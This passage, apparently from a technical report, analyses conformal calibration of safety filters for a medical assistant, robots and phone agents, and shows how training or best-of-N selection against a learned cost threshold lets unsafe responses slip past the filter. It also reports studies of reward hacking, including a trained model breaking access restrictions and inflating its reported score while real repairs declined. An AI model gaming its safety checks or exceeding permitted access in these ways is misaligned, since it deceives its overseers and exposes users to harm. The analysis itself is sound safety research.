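Rating every calibration candidate could have taken up to 192,000 human judgments, so the researchers used Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, in place of human raters. The machine scores came from three copies of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on deliberately skewed samples of online comments. The rank correlations between the copies' scores and the original Detoxify's ratings were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78, where 1 means the same ordering of responses.

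The targets were limits ranging from 0.15 to 0.35 on average toxicity in the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases, with 95% confidence. The paper plots its results without listing exact values. The realized risk stayed at or below the target at all three correlations. The system sampled fewer responses on average before one passed as the correlation rose.

The plots average over 15 random splits of the same prompts, or three for the slowest variant, which is too few to check that 95% of calibration sets meet the target. The classifier's labels are also easier to match than those of a group of physicians would be, because it always gives the same input the same label and the machine scorers began as copies of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the calculation works, but weak evidence that a cost model would match human labels this closely.

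### How large the margin must be

The main variant of the method uses a normal approximation for the margin in step 4. For 95% confidence and n prompts,

upper bound = estimated CVaR + 1.645 × s / [(1 − β)√n]

Here s is the standard deviation of the worst ratings, with every rating below the β quantile raised to that quantile. With 6,000 prompts and β = 0.9, the margin would be about 0.02 if s were 0.1.

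This guarantee is asymptotic, so the confidence level approaches 95% as the number of prompts grows but can be lower for any finite number. The approximation fails badly when the calibration set contains no harmful response that passes. Suppose a physician rates severity from 0 to 10, and every passing answer to 300 prompts gets a 0. The estimated CVaR and s are then both 0, so the upper bound is too. But 300 prompts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 1%. If failures at that rate had a severity of 10, the average severity over the worst 5% of cases would be about 2.

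Chen and colleagues also tested two variants that are valid for any number of prompts. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. With 6,000 prompts, this variant has to set the top 1.75% of ratings to the maximum possible value. If the maximum is 1, those ratings alone contribute 0.175 to the average over the worst 10% of cases, so the variant can meet a target of 0.15 only by refusing everything. The other variant, based on Berk–Jones statistics, is less conservative at the extremes but still needed more samples per response than the normal approximation did.

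The normal approximation is reasonable for 6,000 prompts with many harmful responses. A hospital with 300 prompts and very few harmful responses should use a method valid for small samples, even though the resulting threshold will be stricter.

### Sampling until a response passes

To save computation, Chen and colleagues suggest sampling responses to a new prompt x one at a time and sending the first with a machine score below τ. If a response passes with probability p(x), this takes 1/p(x) attempts on average. Their theorem doesn't cover this procedure, although they present it as an application, because the theorem applies only to responses chosen from a candidate set built as in calibration. Calibration uses a limited number of responses and counts a prompt as harmless if none passes, whereas unlimited sampling continues on those prompts until one does.

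Suppose 5% of prompts are difficult. Each response to them has a 1% chance of passing, and any that pass are unsafe because the scorer has misjudged them. For every other prompt, the first response is safe and passes. If calibration samples 40 responses per prompt, at least one passes for 33% of the difficult prompts, so the violation rate is about 1.7%. With unlimited sampling, a response eventually passes for every difficult prompt, so the violation rate rises to 5%, and a threshold that met a 2% target in calibration no longer meets it. Unlimited sampling would also take an average of about six responses per prompt, most of them for the difficult prompts.

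The candidate set also excludes near-duplicates and text to which the language model assigns low probability, while the suggested procedure samples directly from the model. The first passing response could therefore be one that calibration would have removed. The experiment doesn't test either problem beyond the fortieth response.

The system can solve both problems by applying the same checks in the same order, stopping after the same number of responses and declining if none has passed. The first passing response then always belongs to the calibrated set, so the theorem covers it.

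### Deferring to a safety judge

A system can also pass uncertain cases to a more cautious judge instead of refusing them. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses a primary model that scores responses for helpfulness and a guardian that judges their safety. If the primary model scores one response far enough above the others, the system sends it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the responses with scores close to the top. Conformal risk control sets how large the gap must be, so the calibrated number is a difference in helpfulness scores, not a cost.

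They tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts with two responses each. Annotators marked which response was more helpful, which was safer and how severe any violation was, from 0 to 3. The test used only the 3,552 pairs in which the two severities differed and the more helpful response was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. The guardian was a rule that chose the response with the lower labeled severity, which is equivalent to a human judge who is always right.

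Each of 30 trials used 500 pairs for calibration and another 500 for testing. The loss in the table is how much more severe, on average, the chosen response was than the safer one. The last column, calculated from the reported losses, shows how many pairs the system would have had to defer at random to reach the same loss.

| Target | Loss | More helpful response chosen | Pairs deferred | Random deferrals for the same loss |
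|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.676 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 48% | 19% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 0.482 | 44% | 36% | 29% |
| 0.40 | 0.379 | 39% | 52% | 44% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 33% | 72% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 27% | 82% | 76% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21% | 92% | 88% |

The average loss met every target, as the guarantee requires, but individual trials varied. At the 0.40 target, the standard deviation across trials was 0.064, so many trials probably exceeded the target.

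The description of the loss doesn't quite match these results. With a guardian that scores responses as 0 or 1, the stated formula gives a loss of 0 or 1, but the reported loss is on the severity scale, where a single mistake can count as 3. A bound on how often the system picks the more severe response wouldn't limit the average severity to the same number. If the calibration did use severity, the correction in the rule should have been 3/501 rather than 1/501, a difference of 0.004, which is smaller than the gap between loss and target in every row.

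The last two columns show that a helpfulness gap does not reliably identify the pairs that need a safety judge. At the 0.30 target, the pairs that GPT-4.1 decided alone had an average loss of about 0.87, compared with 0.68 for all pairs. This is partly because the researchers selected data in which the more helpful response was usually the more harmful one, so a clear preference was often for the harmful response. With the extra deferrals, the system chose the more helpful response 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random deferral would at the same loss.

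Another experiment by Overman and Bayati shows how much the primary model matters. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they used GPT-4.1 as the guardian and allowed accuracy to fall at most five percentage points below GPT-4.1's. With the very small GPT-4.1 nano as the primary model, the system deferred 79% of questions. With the stronger GPT-4.1 mini, it deferred 24% and reached slightly higher accuracy, at about half the cost. Some of this saving comes from mini making fewer mistakes, not only from recognizing them better.

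### Actions on a phone

The phone-agent safeguard in *CORA* was tested with a 5% risk target and a held-out pool of 1,075 actions. It executed 90% of proposed actions, and 2.4% of all proposed actions were both harmful and executed. Conformal risk control usually comes much closer to its target with this many labels. The gap could be due to ties among the highest risk scores or to a calibration sample with more harmful actions.

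The safeguard normally keeps the user's original instruction fixed, so that text on the screen, such as a fake security alert, can't replace it. Without this protection, the risk score was weaker, and calibration had to set a much stricter threshold to stay within the target, lowering it from 0.952 to 0.378. The rate of executed harm was 4.2%.

A second model handles the rejected actions by asking the user to confirm, telling the agent to reconsider or ending the task. In a separate test of this model at the same threshold of 0.952, the agent executed 93.3% of actions, and the rate of executed harm was 5.7%, which is above the target. If the two tests used the same actions, the agent executed about 36 more of them than before, and about 35 of those were harmful. The rate probably rose because some actions went ahead after the filter rejected them, which the conformal bound doesn't cover.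 When simple rules replaced the second model, the rate was 8.8%. A medical assistant could fail in the same way if it rewrote rejected answers and sent them without scoring them again.

*CORA* also reports a rate of 4.4% on its own benchmark of 150 harmful tasks. People wrote those tasks separately from the calibration data, so the two sets aren't exchangeable, and a rate below 5% on the benchmark doesn't confirm the guarantee.

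### The price of a poor ranking

In all these systems, a worse score makes it more expensive to meet the same target. To see how much more, suppose the costs of safe and unsafe responses follow two normal curves with the same spread. A common measure of ranking quality is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random unsafe response has a higher cost than a random safe one. The table shows the share of safe responses a filter must refuse to meet a given miss rate:

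| AUC | Safe responses refused, 5% miss rate | Safe responses refused, 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random scores) | 95% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 92% |
| 0.86 | 55% | 79% |
| 0.97 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.97 for the original Detoxify and 0.86 for the retrained copy with the lowest correlation. Under these assumptions, both classifiers could meet a 5% miss rate, but the copy would refuse more than three times as many safe responses. If nearly all responses were safe, a system that samples responses until one passes would need at least 2.2 attempts on average with the copy, compared with 1.2 with the original.

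Mootz and colleagues measured this drawback directly when they compared their three filter designs for robots. In the simulation, a ball has to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The planner relies on a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The first filter uses these numbers to judge whether an action is safe. The second uses a world model that also learned from safety labels, and the third has a separate image network trained only on safety labels.

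The three filters were calibrated on 598 dangerous actions with a 2% limit on the miss rate. In testing, they accepted 1.8%, 2.1% and 2.1% of dangerous actions, but refused 30%, 32% and 16% of safe ones.

The first filter refuses so many safe actions because its world model has discarded the position of the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. In every pair, the first filter either accepted the action in both scenes or refused it in both, while the third accepted the safe action and refused the dangerous one in 86% of pairs. A cost model that can't detect a missing warning about young infants would have the same problem, because it would assign nearly the same cost to answers with and without the warning.

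Mootz and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified filter that groups similar situations and actions into cells and makes one decision for each cell. To refuse every recorded dangerous action, such a filter must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with one. These were 96% to 97% of safe actions for the first design and 44% to 46% for the third. The actual filters refused far fewer safe actions because they could make different decisions within a cell and were allowed to miss 2% of dangerous actions.

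The difference between designs depends heavily on the target:

| Limit on miss rate | Safe actions refused, first design | Safe actions refused, third design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

With a limit of 20%, the choice of design made almost no difference. Under stricter limits, a filter must catch the dangerous actions that look most like safe ones, and if the cost model ranks actions poorly, the filter can do that only by refusing many safe actions. A developer who expects to tighten the limit later therefore has more reason to improve the cost model now.

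The first filter missed only 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but it missed 15% of those that were dangerous only because of the block. The third filter missed 3% of that group. The first filter still met its limit because most collisions involved walls, which it could predict from the ball's position and speed.

In episodes where the block didn't cut off the route, the planner reached the goal 72% of the time both without a filter and with the third filter. With the first two filters it reached the goal only 39% and 32% of the time, mostly because they stopped the ball before it got there. The third filter cut the share of episodes ending in a collision from 48% to about 7%, and the first two cut it further. The 2% guarantee doesn't apply to these runs because the calibration actions were random, while the planner chose its actions to reach a goal. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the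 bound to a planner's actions for future work.

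## How training against the threshold breaks the guarantee

Suppose the medical developer keeps the cost model and the threshold of 0.4, and trains a new policy, π, to earn as much reward as possible while keeping costs below 0.4. The physicians labelled responses from π₀, so the 5% limit on the violation rate applies to π₀ and not to π. Training can make violations much more common, because an unsafe response can still earn a high reward if the cost model mistakenly scores it below 0.4.

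### Where the proof fails

One step of the proof still holds when π writes the next response. The developer's threshold, τ̂, is never higher than τ*, the threshold the developer would choose if physicians had labelled that response too.

The other step relied on exchangeability. At τ*, at most ten of the 200 responses are both unsafe and accepted. If π₀ wrote all 200, the new response has at most a 5% chance of being one of the unsafe, accepted ones. If π wrote the new response, that chance can be anything up to 100%. In an extreme case, π answers every question with the same unsafe response, which has a cost of −3. The threshold of 0.4 then accepts nine unsafe labelled responses and the new one, which is within the proof's limit of ten, but the patient reads the new one and so gets an unsafe response every time.

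The size of the error depends on the likelihood ratio, π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), which measures how much more often π gives a response than π₀ did. For a fixed threshold, and a policy π that gives only responses π₀ could also give,

violation rate of π = violation rate of π₀ × w

where w is the average likelihood ratio over π₀'s accepted unsafe responses. If training makes these responses six times as likely on average, a violation rate of 5% becomes 30%.

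A common training method maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from π₀. As Balashankar and colleagues note, the best policy then multiplies π₀'s probability for each response by an exponential function of its reward. If the developer also forbids responses that fail the threshold, the result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/η) if C(x, y) < τ, and 0 otherwise

where η is the weight of the penalty. In the calibration set, the threshold of 0.4 accepted nine unsafe responses and 131 safe ones, and rejected the other 59. Suppose π₀'s responses to every prompt have these proportions. If all accepted responses earn the same reward, training only moves the probability of the rejected responses to the accepted ones, and the violation rate rises from 9/199 (4.5%) to 9/140 (6.4%). If the accepted unsafe responses earn 2η more than the safe ones, each counts e², or about 7.4, times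 as much, and the rate is 34%. If they earn η less, it falls to 2.5%.

Training against τ̂ also makes π depend on the calibration set, because the developer used that set to choose τ̂. With π₀, strict thresholds at some hospitals made up for lax ones at others. But a policy trained against a lax threshold can give many more of the unsafe responses that the threshold lets through. Hospitals with strict thresholds can't offset this increase, because their rates of unsafe responses were already low.

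This is an example of feedback covariate shift, in which decisions based on earlier data change the cases that come later. Prinster and colleagues point out that conformal methods can give guarantees for any fixed policy, but using the results to select a policy invalidates those guarantees. A developer who estimates the risk of many candidate policies, then deploys the most rewarding one that seems safe enough, will tend to choose one whose risk they underestimated.

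### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Selection can cause the same problem without any training. In best-of-16 selection, π₀ writes 16 responses, the filter removes those that fail the threshold, and the assistant sends the remaining one with the highest reward. Suppose that for every prompt, 75% of π₀'s responses are safe and accepted, 5% are unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejects the other 20%. If the accepted unsafe responses always earn the most reward, the assistant sends one whenever the 16 include at least one. The violation rate is then

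1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

so a filter with a violation rate of 5% on single responses has a rate of 56% after selection. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, derive the same formula. They use the term "safety hacking" for the selection of a response that passes a learned filter but is actually unsafe. A lower starting rate only delays the problem. At 1%, best-of-16 gives a rate of 15%, and the rate passes 50% with 69 responses.

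These are worst cases, because the unsafe responses always have higher rewards than the safe ones. The next table keeps the same proportions but varies the rewards. Except in the first and last rows, rewards follow normal distributions, and the differences are in standard deviations of the safe responses' rewards.

| Rewards of accepted unsafe responses, compared with accepted safe ones | Violation rate, best of 16 |
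|---|---|
| Always lower | almost 0% |
| 1 standard deviation lower on average | 0.9% |
| Same distribution | 6% |
| Same average, twice the spread | 16% |
| 1 standard deviation higher on average | 21% |
| 2 standard deviations higher on average | 40% |
| Always higher | 56% |

If reward is unrelated to safety, selection does little harm. The rate rises from 5% to about 6% only because the assistant rarely declines, since at least one of the 16 responses almost always passes the filter. If safe responses tend to get higher rewards, selection makes the assistant safer. A reward model trained on the preferences of physicians who value warnings might have this effect, while one trained on the preferences of patients who like short, confident answers might make the assistant less safe.

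The row with twice the spread shows why a developer can't rely on average rewards. The safe and unsafe responses there have the same average reward, but more of the unsafe ones have very high rewards, and the system selects the response with the highest reward. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the rewards of unsafe responses have a sufficiently heavier upper tail, the probability of sending an unsafe response approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, however rare unsafe responses are.

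The distribution of violations across prompts matters too. Suppose π₀ always gives an accepted unsafe response to 5% of prompts and never does so for the rest. The violation rate is then 5% with or without selection, because every response to a given prompt has the same outcome. If half the prompts instead have a 10% chance of a violation per response, best-of-16 selection can raise the overall rate from 5% to as much as 41%. A calibration set with one response per prompt can't distinguish these situations, so it gives the same threshold in each case.

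Wachi and colleagues also ran an experiment with 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. They generated 256 responses to each with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and filtered them with Llama Guard 3, a publicly available safety classifier. They then used a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark to label which responses were actually unsafe. When the system took a single response per prompt, 9.1% of those that passed the filter were unsafe. When it chose the best of 256 with Safe RLHF's reward model, the figure rose to 13.4%. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%.

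The candidates, filter and safety judgments were the same for both reward models, so the difference came from the ranking. On 1.6% of prompts, every response that passed the filter was unsafe, so either reward model would have selected an unsafe one. On another 11.7%, Safe RLHF's reward model ranked an unsafe response above all the safe ones, compared with 5.3% for Skywork. Safe RLHF's reward model learned from helpfulness rankings alone, so it may well have favoured responses that complied with harmful requests.

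The increase of about four percentage points is much smaller than the worst case, but it was measured on deliberately harmful requests, and patients' questions would give different figures. The filter's threshold was also fixed in advance rather than calibrated, and a classifier, not people, judged safety. Wachi and colleagues suggest that methods which repeatedly steer towards high scores might amplify the filter's errors more than this kind of selection does, but they didn't test any such methods.

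### More, different and borderline unsafe responses

Training can raise the violation rate in three ways, and they affect the miss rate differently.

In the simplest case, π gives more unsafe responses of the same kinds as before, perhaps because its answers are longer and contain more mistakes. As with the harder questions in the earlier example, the violation rate rises but the miss rate doesn't. The guarantee on the miss rate still holds, because its proof requires only that the new unsafe responses be exchangeable with the labelled unsafe ones.

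Training can also change what kinds of unsafe responses the policy gives. Suppose 20% of π₀'s responses are unsafe and the filter misses 5% of those, so the violation rate is 1%. Nearly all of π₀'s unsafe responses recommend wrong doses, which the cost model recognizes. Half of π's unsafe responses recommend wrong doses, and the other half leave out warnings. If the filter misses 5% of the wrong doses and 50% of the missing warnings, it misses 27.5% of π's unsafe responses overall. With 20% of π's responses still unsafe, the violation rate rises to 5.5%.

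The first robot filter that Mootz and colleagues tested has this weakness, because it recognizes walls much better than the block. If training taught the robot to avoid walls, so that only collisions with the block remained, the filter's miss rate could rise to 15%, despite its 2% limit.

Finally, training can concentrate responses just below the threshold, where they are more likely to be unsafe. In the earlier sample of 200 answers, τ = 1 gave a violation rate of 5%, but five of the 30 answers with costs from 0 to 1 were unsafe. Suppose more detailed answers get more reward but also have higher costs, so training moves all of π's answers into this range. If the cost model is as reliable there as before, the violation rate is 5/30, or 17%. Small errors in the threshold also matter more. If costs are spread evenly over the range, changing τ by 0.1 affects about three of π₀'s 200 answers,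 but about 20 of every 200 answers from π.

Crowding can also make the miss rate misleading. If all of π's responses pass the threshold, the miss rate is 100%, even if very few of them are unsafe. Suppose 20% of π₀'s responses were unsafe and the filter missed a quarter of them, while only 2% of π's are unsafe and the filter misses them all. The miss rate rises from 25% to 100%, but the violation rate falls from 5% to 2%, so patients are better off. For a policy trained against a threshold, the violation rate is the better measure of the harm that reaches patients.

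### Limits on average cost

Many training methods limit the average cost instead of requiring each response to pass, so low costs can offset high ones. If 90% of π's responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9, the average is 0, so π meets an average limit of 0 even though 10% of its responses fail a threshold of 0. If all of those responses are unsafe and the assistant no longer uses the filter, patients receive unsafe responses at least 10% of the time.

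Training can make this worse even if no response looks more harmful than before. If π learns to add a stock phrase that lowers the cost of its safe answers from −1 to −2, patients are no safer, but the share of responses at +9 can now rise to 2/11, or 18%, before the average exceeds the limit.

A limit on the average does bound the share of failing responses if costs have a known minimum, but the limit must be very strict. If no cost can be below −5, Markov's inequality gives

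P(C ≥ τ) ≤ (d + 5)/(τ + 5)

where d is the limit on the average. For τ = 0, guaranteeing that at most 5% of responses fail requires d = −4.75, which is almost the lowest possible average. If the developer sets d equal to τ, the bound is 100%.

Pandit and colleagues avoid the averaging problem by penalizing each response separately. They score a response by r(x, y) − λ(C(x, y) − d)₊, where λ weights the penalty and the subscript + sets negative values to zero. With d = 0, a response at +9 loses 9λ, and responses at −1 get no bonus to offset that loss. A failing response can still score highest if its reward is high enough, so a finite λ discourages failures but doesn't rule them out.

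A policy whose responses all pass the threshold can still have a high violation rate. Both kinds of constraint use only the learned cost, so an unsafe response with a learned cost of −0.1 passes without penalty. Keeping the filter after training would block the responses at +9, but not this one.

### Experiments on optimizing learned scores

The best-known measurements concern rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons, then optimized a language model against a proxy. As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

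They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, which is zero if the two are identical. With d now standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(g − h × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(g − h × log d)

Here g and h are constants fitted separately for each method, and the gold score starts at zero. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = g/(2h) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

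Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced the damage, but a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the policy writing responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If the proxy's errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy predicts. A cost model can fail in the same way when training produces new kinds of unsafe responses.

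Later work found the problem in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4 as the judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing average proxy and gold scores misses disagreements at high rewards, which have more influence on training. That argument is consistent with Wachi and colleagues' result about upper tails.

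Balashankar and colleagues report less reward hacking when they replace each reward with its rank among π₀'s responses to the same prompt. One likely reason is that a rank has a maximum, so a response with an extreme score gains little over one that scores higher than most of π₀'s responses. But the conversion preserves the reward model's ordering, so an unsafe response that the reward model scores highest still ranks first.

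In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, became 43 percentage points less accurate on 320 held-out legal questions while its proxy reward rose. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected only four. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

Much of the decline may have come early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions dropped from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL divergence reached only about 0.007. If that figure covered whole responses, accuracy could not have changed by as much as ten percentage points, so it is probably an average per token (word or part of a word). A developer should check which kind of KL value is logged before being reassured by a small one.

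These experiments measure quality or accuracy, but *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) measures violations before and after training. In one task, a model had access to computing resources, including some it had no permission to use. Training on task reward improved the model's legitimate work, but the model also broke the access restrictions much more often when doing so earned more reward. In another task, training raised the reported score nearly to its maximum while actual repairs declined.

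After training, some violations appeared on tasks where the original model had shown none. But a model with a true violation rate of a few percent could easily show none in the 48 attempts made per setting, so training may have amplified rare behaviour rather than created something new. Such rare behaviour is still a problem for calibration, because a small labelled sample could miss it too.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that calibrates a safety threshold conformally on one policy, trains another policy against it, and measures the second policy's violation rate with independent labels. Prinster and colleagues come close in an experiment on biological sequence design, but they calibrate how far the policy may move rather than a threshold on its costs. The evidence that training would break a calibrated threshold is therefore limited to the failed proof and experiments on similar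 systems, which don't show how much the violation rate would rise for a medical assistant.

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds during training to decide how many responses to generate per prompt, rather than to limit harm. Its guarantee applies to any fixed policy, but training changes the policy, so the method periodically recalculates the thresholds with new responses from the current one. This takes little effort because a program can check the answers to its tasks, such as mathematics and code. The medical developer would need physicians to read a new set of responses each time.

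## Bounds that hold when the policy changes by a limited amount

Suppose patients keep asking the same kinds of questions and only the policy changes. If π stays close to π₀, the physicians' labels still provide an upper bound on its violation rate. The bound's tightness depends on how the developer measures the change, and even moderate training can make the bound too loose to be informative.

### A cap on the likelihood ratio

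At a fixed threshold, π's violation rate is π₀'s rate multiplied by the average likelihood ratio over π₀'s accepted unsafe responses. If no response is more than β times as likely under π as under π₀, that average is at most β, so

violation rate of π ≤ β × violation rate of π₀

Averaged over calibration sets, the right-hand side is at most βα. With α = 5%, doubling the probability of some responses can raise the rate to 10%, and at a ratio of 20 the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The inequality holds at every threshold, so it also covers a policy trained against τ, provided the developer fixed β beforehand.

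A policy reaches this bound by making every accepted unsafe response β times as likely and every other response less likely by a common factor. With β = 4, the violation rate rises from 5% to 20%, and every other response becomes 84% as likely as before.

### Total variation and KL divergence

A single response can break a cap on the ratio, so it is often easier to limit an overall distance. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses, here averaged over prompts. The accepted unsafe responses are one such set, so

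violation rate of π ≤ violation rate of π₀ + total-variation distance

If the policy changes by a distance of 3%, a 5% rate can rise to as much as 8%. It reaches 8% when 3% of the policy's probability moves from other responses to unsafe ones that are accepted. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for arbitrary shifts that adds up the distances for all n calibration cases. With 300 labels and a distance of 1% for each, that bound would add 300 percentage points, while the simpler bound adds one. The simpler bound is therefore much tighter when all the labels come from one policy.

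Training logs more often record the KL divergence of π from π₀, which is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over π's own responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. To get a bound from it, sort all responses into two groups, the accepted unsafe ones and everything else. Merging responses into groups can't increase the KL divergence. If a is π₀'s violation rate, r is π's and D is the KL divergence, then

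r ln(r/a) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/(1 − a)] ≤ D

The bound is the highest r that satisfies this, which a computer can find by trial and error. For a = 1% and D = 0.1, the bound is about 8%. At r = 8.05%, the two terms are 0.168 and −0.068, which sum to 0.100.

| KL divergence | Highest rate, starting from 1% | Highest rate, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| 0.1 nats | 8.0% | 17% |
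| 1 nat | 36% | 56% |

At r = 100%, the left side equals ln(1/a). The bound therefore no longer limits r once the KL divergence reaches 4.6 nats for a = 1%, or 3.0 nats for a = 5%. A common shortcut uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(D/2). For a = 1% and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the shortcut gives an upper bound of 23% instead of 8%.

In the worst case at 0.1 nats, π makes the accepted unsafe responses about eight times as likely and multiplies the probability of every other response by 0.93. Ordinary training that maximizes reward minus a KL penalty with weight η produces this policy if the reward is about 2.2η higher for every accepted unsafe response than for every other response.

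A KL penalty also doesn't cap the ratio. If π₀ gives a certain response once in 100,000 times and π gives it once in 100, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.06 nats even though the ratio is 1,000. But a cap of β on the ratio does limit KL and related divergences, as Prinster and colleagues note, and for KL the limit is ln β.

### Testing the bounds on best-of-16

Best-of-16 selection is a useful test because its effect on probabilities is known exactly. Let u be the share of π₀'s responses to a prompt that rank below a given response by reward, with rejected responses ranked last. The selected response has the highest u of 16 random draws, so its likelihood ratio is 16u¹⁵, which reaches 16 at the top of the ranking. The KL divergence is ln 16 − 15/16, or 1.84 nats, and the total-variation distance is 0.78.

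Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, derive bounds for a whole family of measures called f-divergences, which includes KL. Another member is the χ² divergence, the average squared likelihood ratio under π₀ minus 1. For it, their result becomes

r ≤ a + √[χ² × a(1 − a)]

They define this divergence with a factor of ½. Their printed formula needs that factor, but the definition beside the formula omits it. For best-of-16, χ² is 256/31 − 1, or about 7.26.

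| Measure | Value | Highest rate, starting from 5% | Starting rate that guarantees 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 80% | 0.3125% |
| Total variation | 0.78 | 83% | none |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 78% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| χ² divergence | 7.26 | 64% | 0.034% |
| Exact worst case | | 56% | 0.32% |

All four bounds are higher than the exact worst case, because each allows for policies that do more damage than best-of-16 can. To reach 80%, a policy would have to make every accepted unsafe response 16 times as likely. Best-of-16 does this only at the very top of the ranking, and over the top 5% it makes responses 11.2 times as likely on average.

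In the last column, the likelihood ratio gives the tightest of the four bounds. When violations are very rare, all of them can be at the top of the ranking, where the ratio is close to 16, so this bound is almost exact. The KL bound is useless there because raising a rare event to a 5% rate requires little KL. If the event is ten times rarer under π₀, raising it to 5% requires only about 0.115 nats more.

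### Stricter calibration in advance

The developer can use these bounds before training by calibrating π₀ to a stricter target. To keep π's violation rate at or below 5% with ratios of up to 16, the target for π₀ is 5%/16, or 0.3125%. Conformal risk control needs at least 1/0.003125 − 1 = 319 labels to meet this target, and with exactly 319 the filter must reject every unsafe response in the calibration set. With n labels, the developer can allow ratios up to α(n + 1), so at α = 5% the 300 verdicts allow ratios up to about 15.

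Those numbers are for the average guarantee. A guarantee with 95% confidence requires 958 labels at the same ratio of 16. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) credits this version to Park and colleagues and notes that its error rate is typically far below the target. If training never favours unsafe responses, the medical assistant's violation rate stays near 0.3%, but the filter, built for the worst case, withholds many safe answers from patients.

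A KL budget gets expensive much faster. These are the requirements for keeping π's rate at 5%:

| KL divergence | Calibrate π₀ to | Labels, average guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 2.5% | 40 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.27% | about 370 |
| 1 nat | 4 × 10⁻⁹% | about 26 billion |

Cauchois and colleagues' robust method works the same way. It seeks the threshold that would be safe for every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration data. They prove that this is an ordinary conformal threshold at a stricter level, which depends only on the target, the type of divergence and its limit. For KL, solving the inequality above gives that level. A small correction for the size of the calibration set makes the guarantee exact.

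The method needs a limit on the divergence, and Cauchois and colleagues suggest estimating one from the calibration data. They search for groups of similar inputs on which the model does badly, then choose a limit large enough to cover those groups. This is reasonable if future cases are a new mixture of the present ones. But training may favour responses that π₀ almost never gave, and the 300 labelled responses would include none of them. The medical developer should instead use a divergence it has measured or enforced.

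### How much training uses up

Few training runs would stay within these limits. Gao and colleagues' experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt correspond to a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, and their experiments with 60,000 correspond to about 10 nats. Both exceed the 3.0 nats at which the bound for a 5% rate disappears.

The legal model in *Better Call Reward* seems to have changed much less, with a logged KL divergence of only about 0.007 after its early drop in accuracy. If that figure is an average per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 1.4 nats, and the bound would allow a 5% violation rate to rise to 67%. To stay within 0.1 nats, a 200-token answer can average at most 0.0005 nats per token.

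Likelihood ratios grow even faster, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, 200 tokens add up to 10 nats, so a typical response from π is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under π₀. Calibrating for such a ratio would take about 440,000 labels. Even if a cap kept every token from becoming more than 2% more likely, a 200-token response could become 1.02²⁰⁰, or 52, times as likely.

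### Weighting the labels

A worst-case bound assumes that training increases the probability of unsafe responses as much as possible. The developer can get a tighter bound by calculating how much more or less likely training has made each labelled response and weighting its label by that ratio.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for cases where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels doesn't. A change of policy fits if the input is the prompt together with the response, because a physician's verdict depends on what the response says, not on which policy wrote it. Most users of the method have to estimate the ratio from data, but the developer can calculate it because both policies assign a probability to any text.

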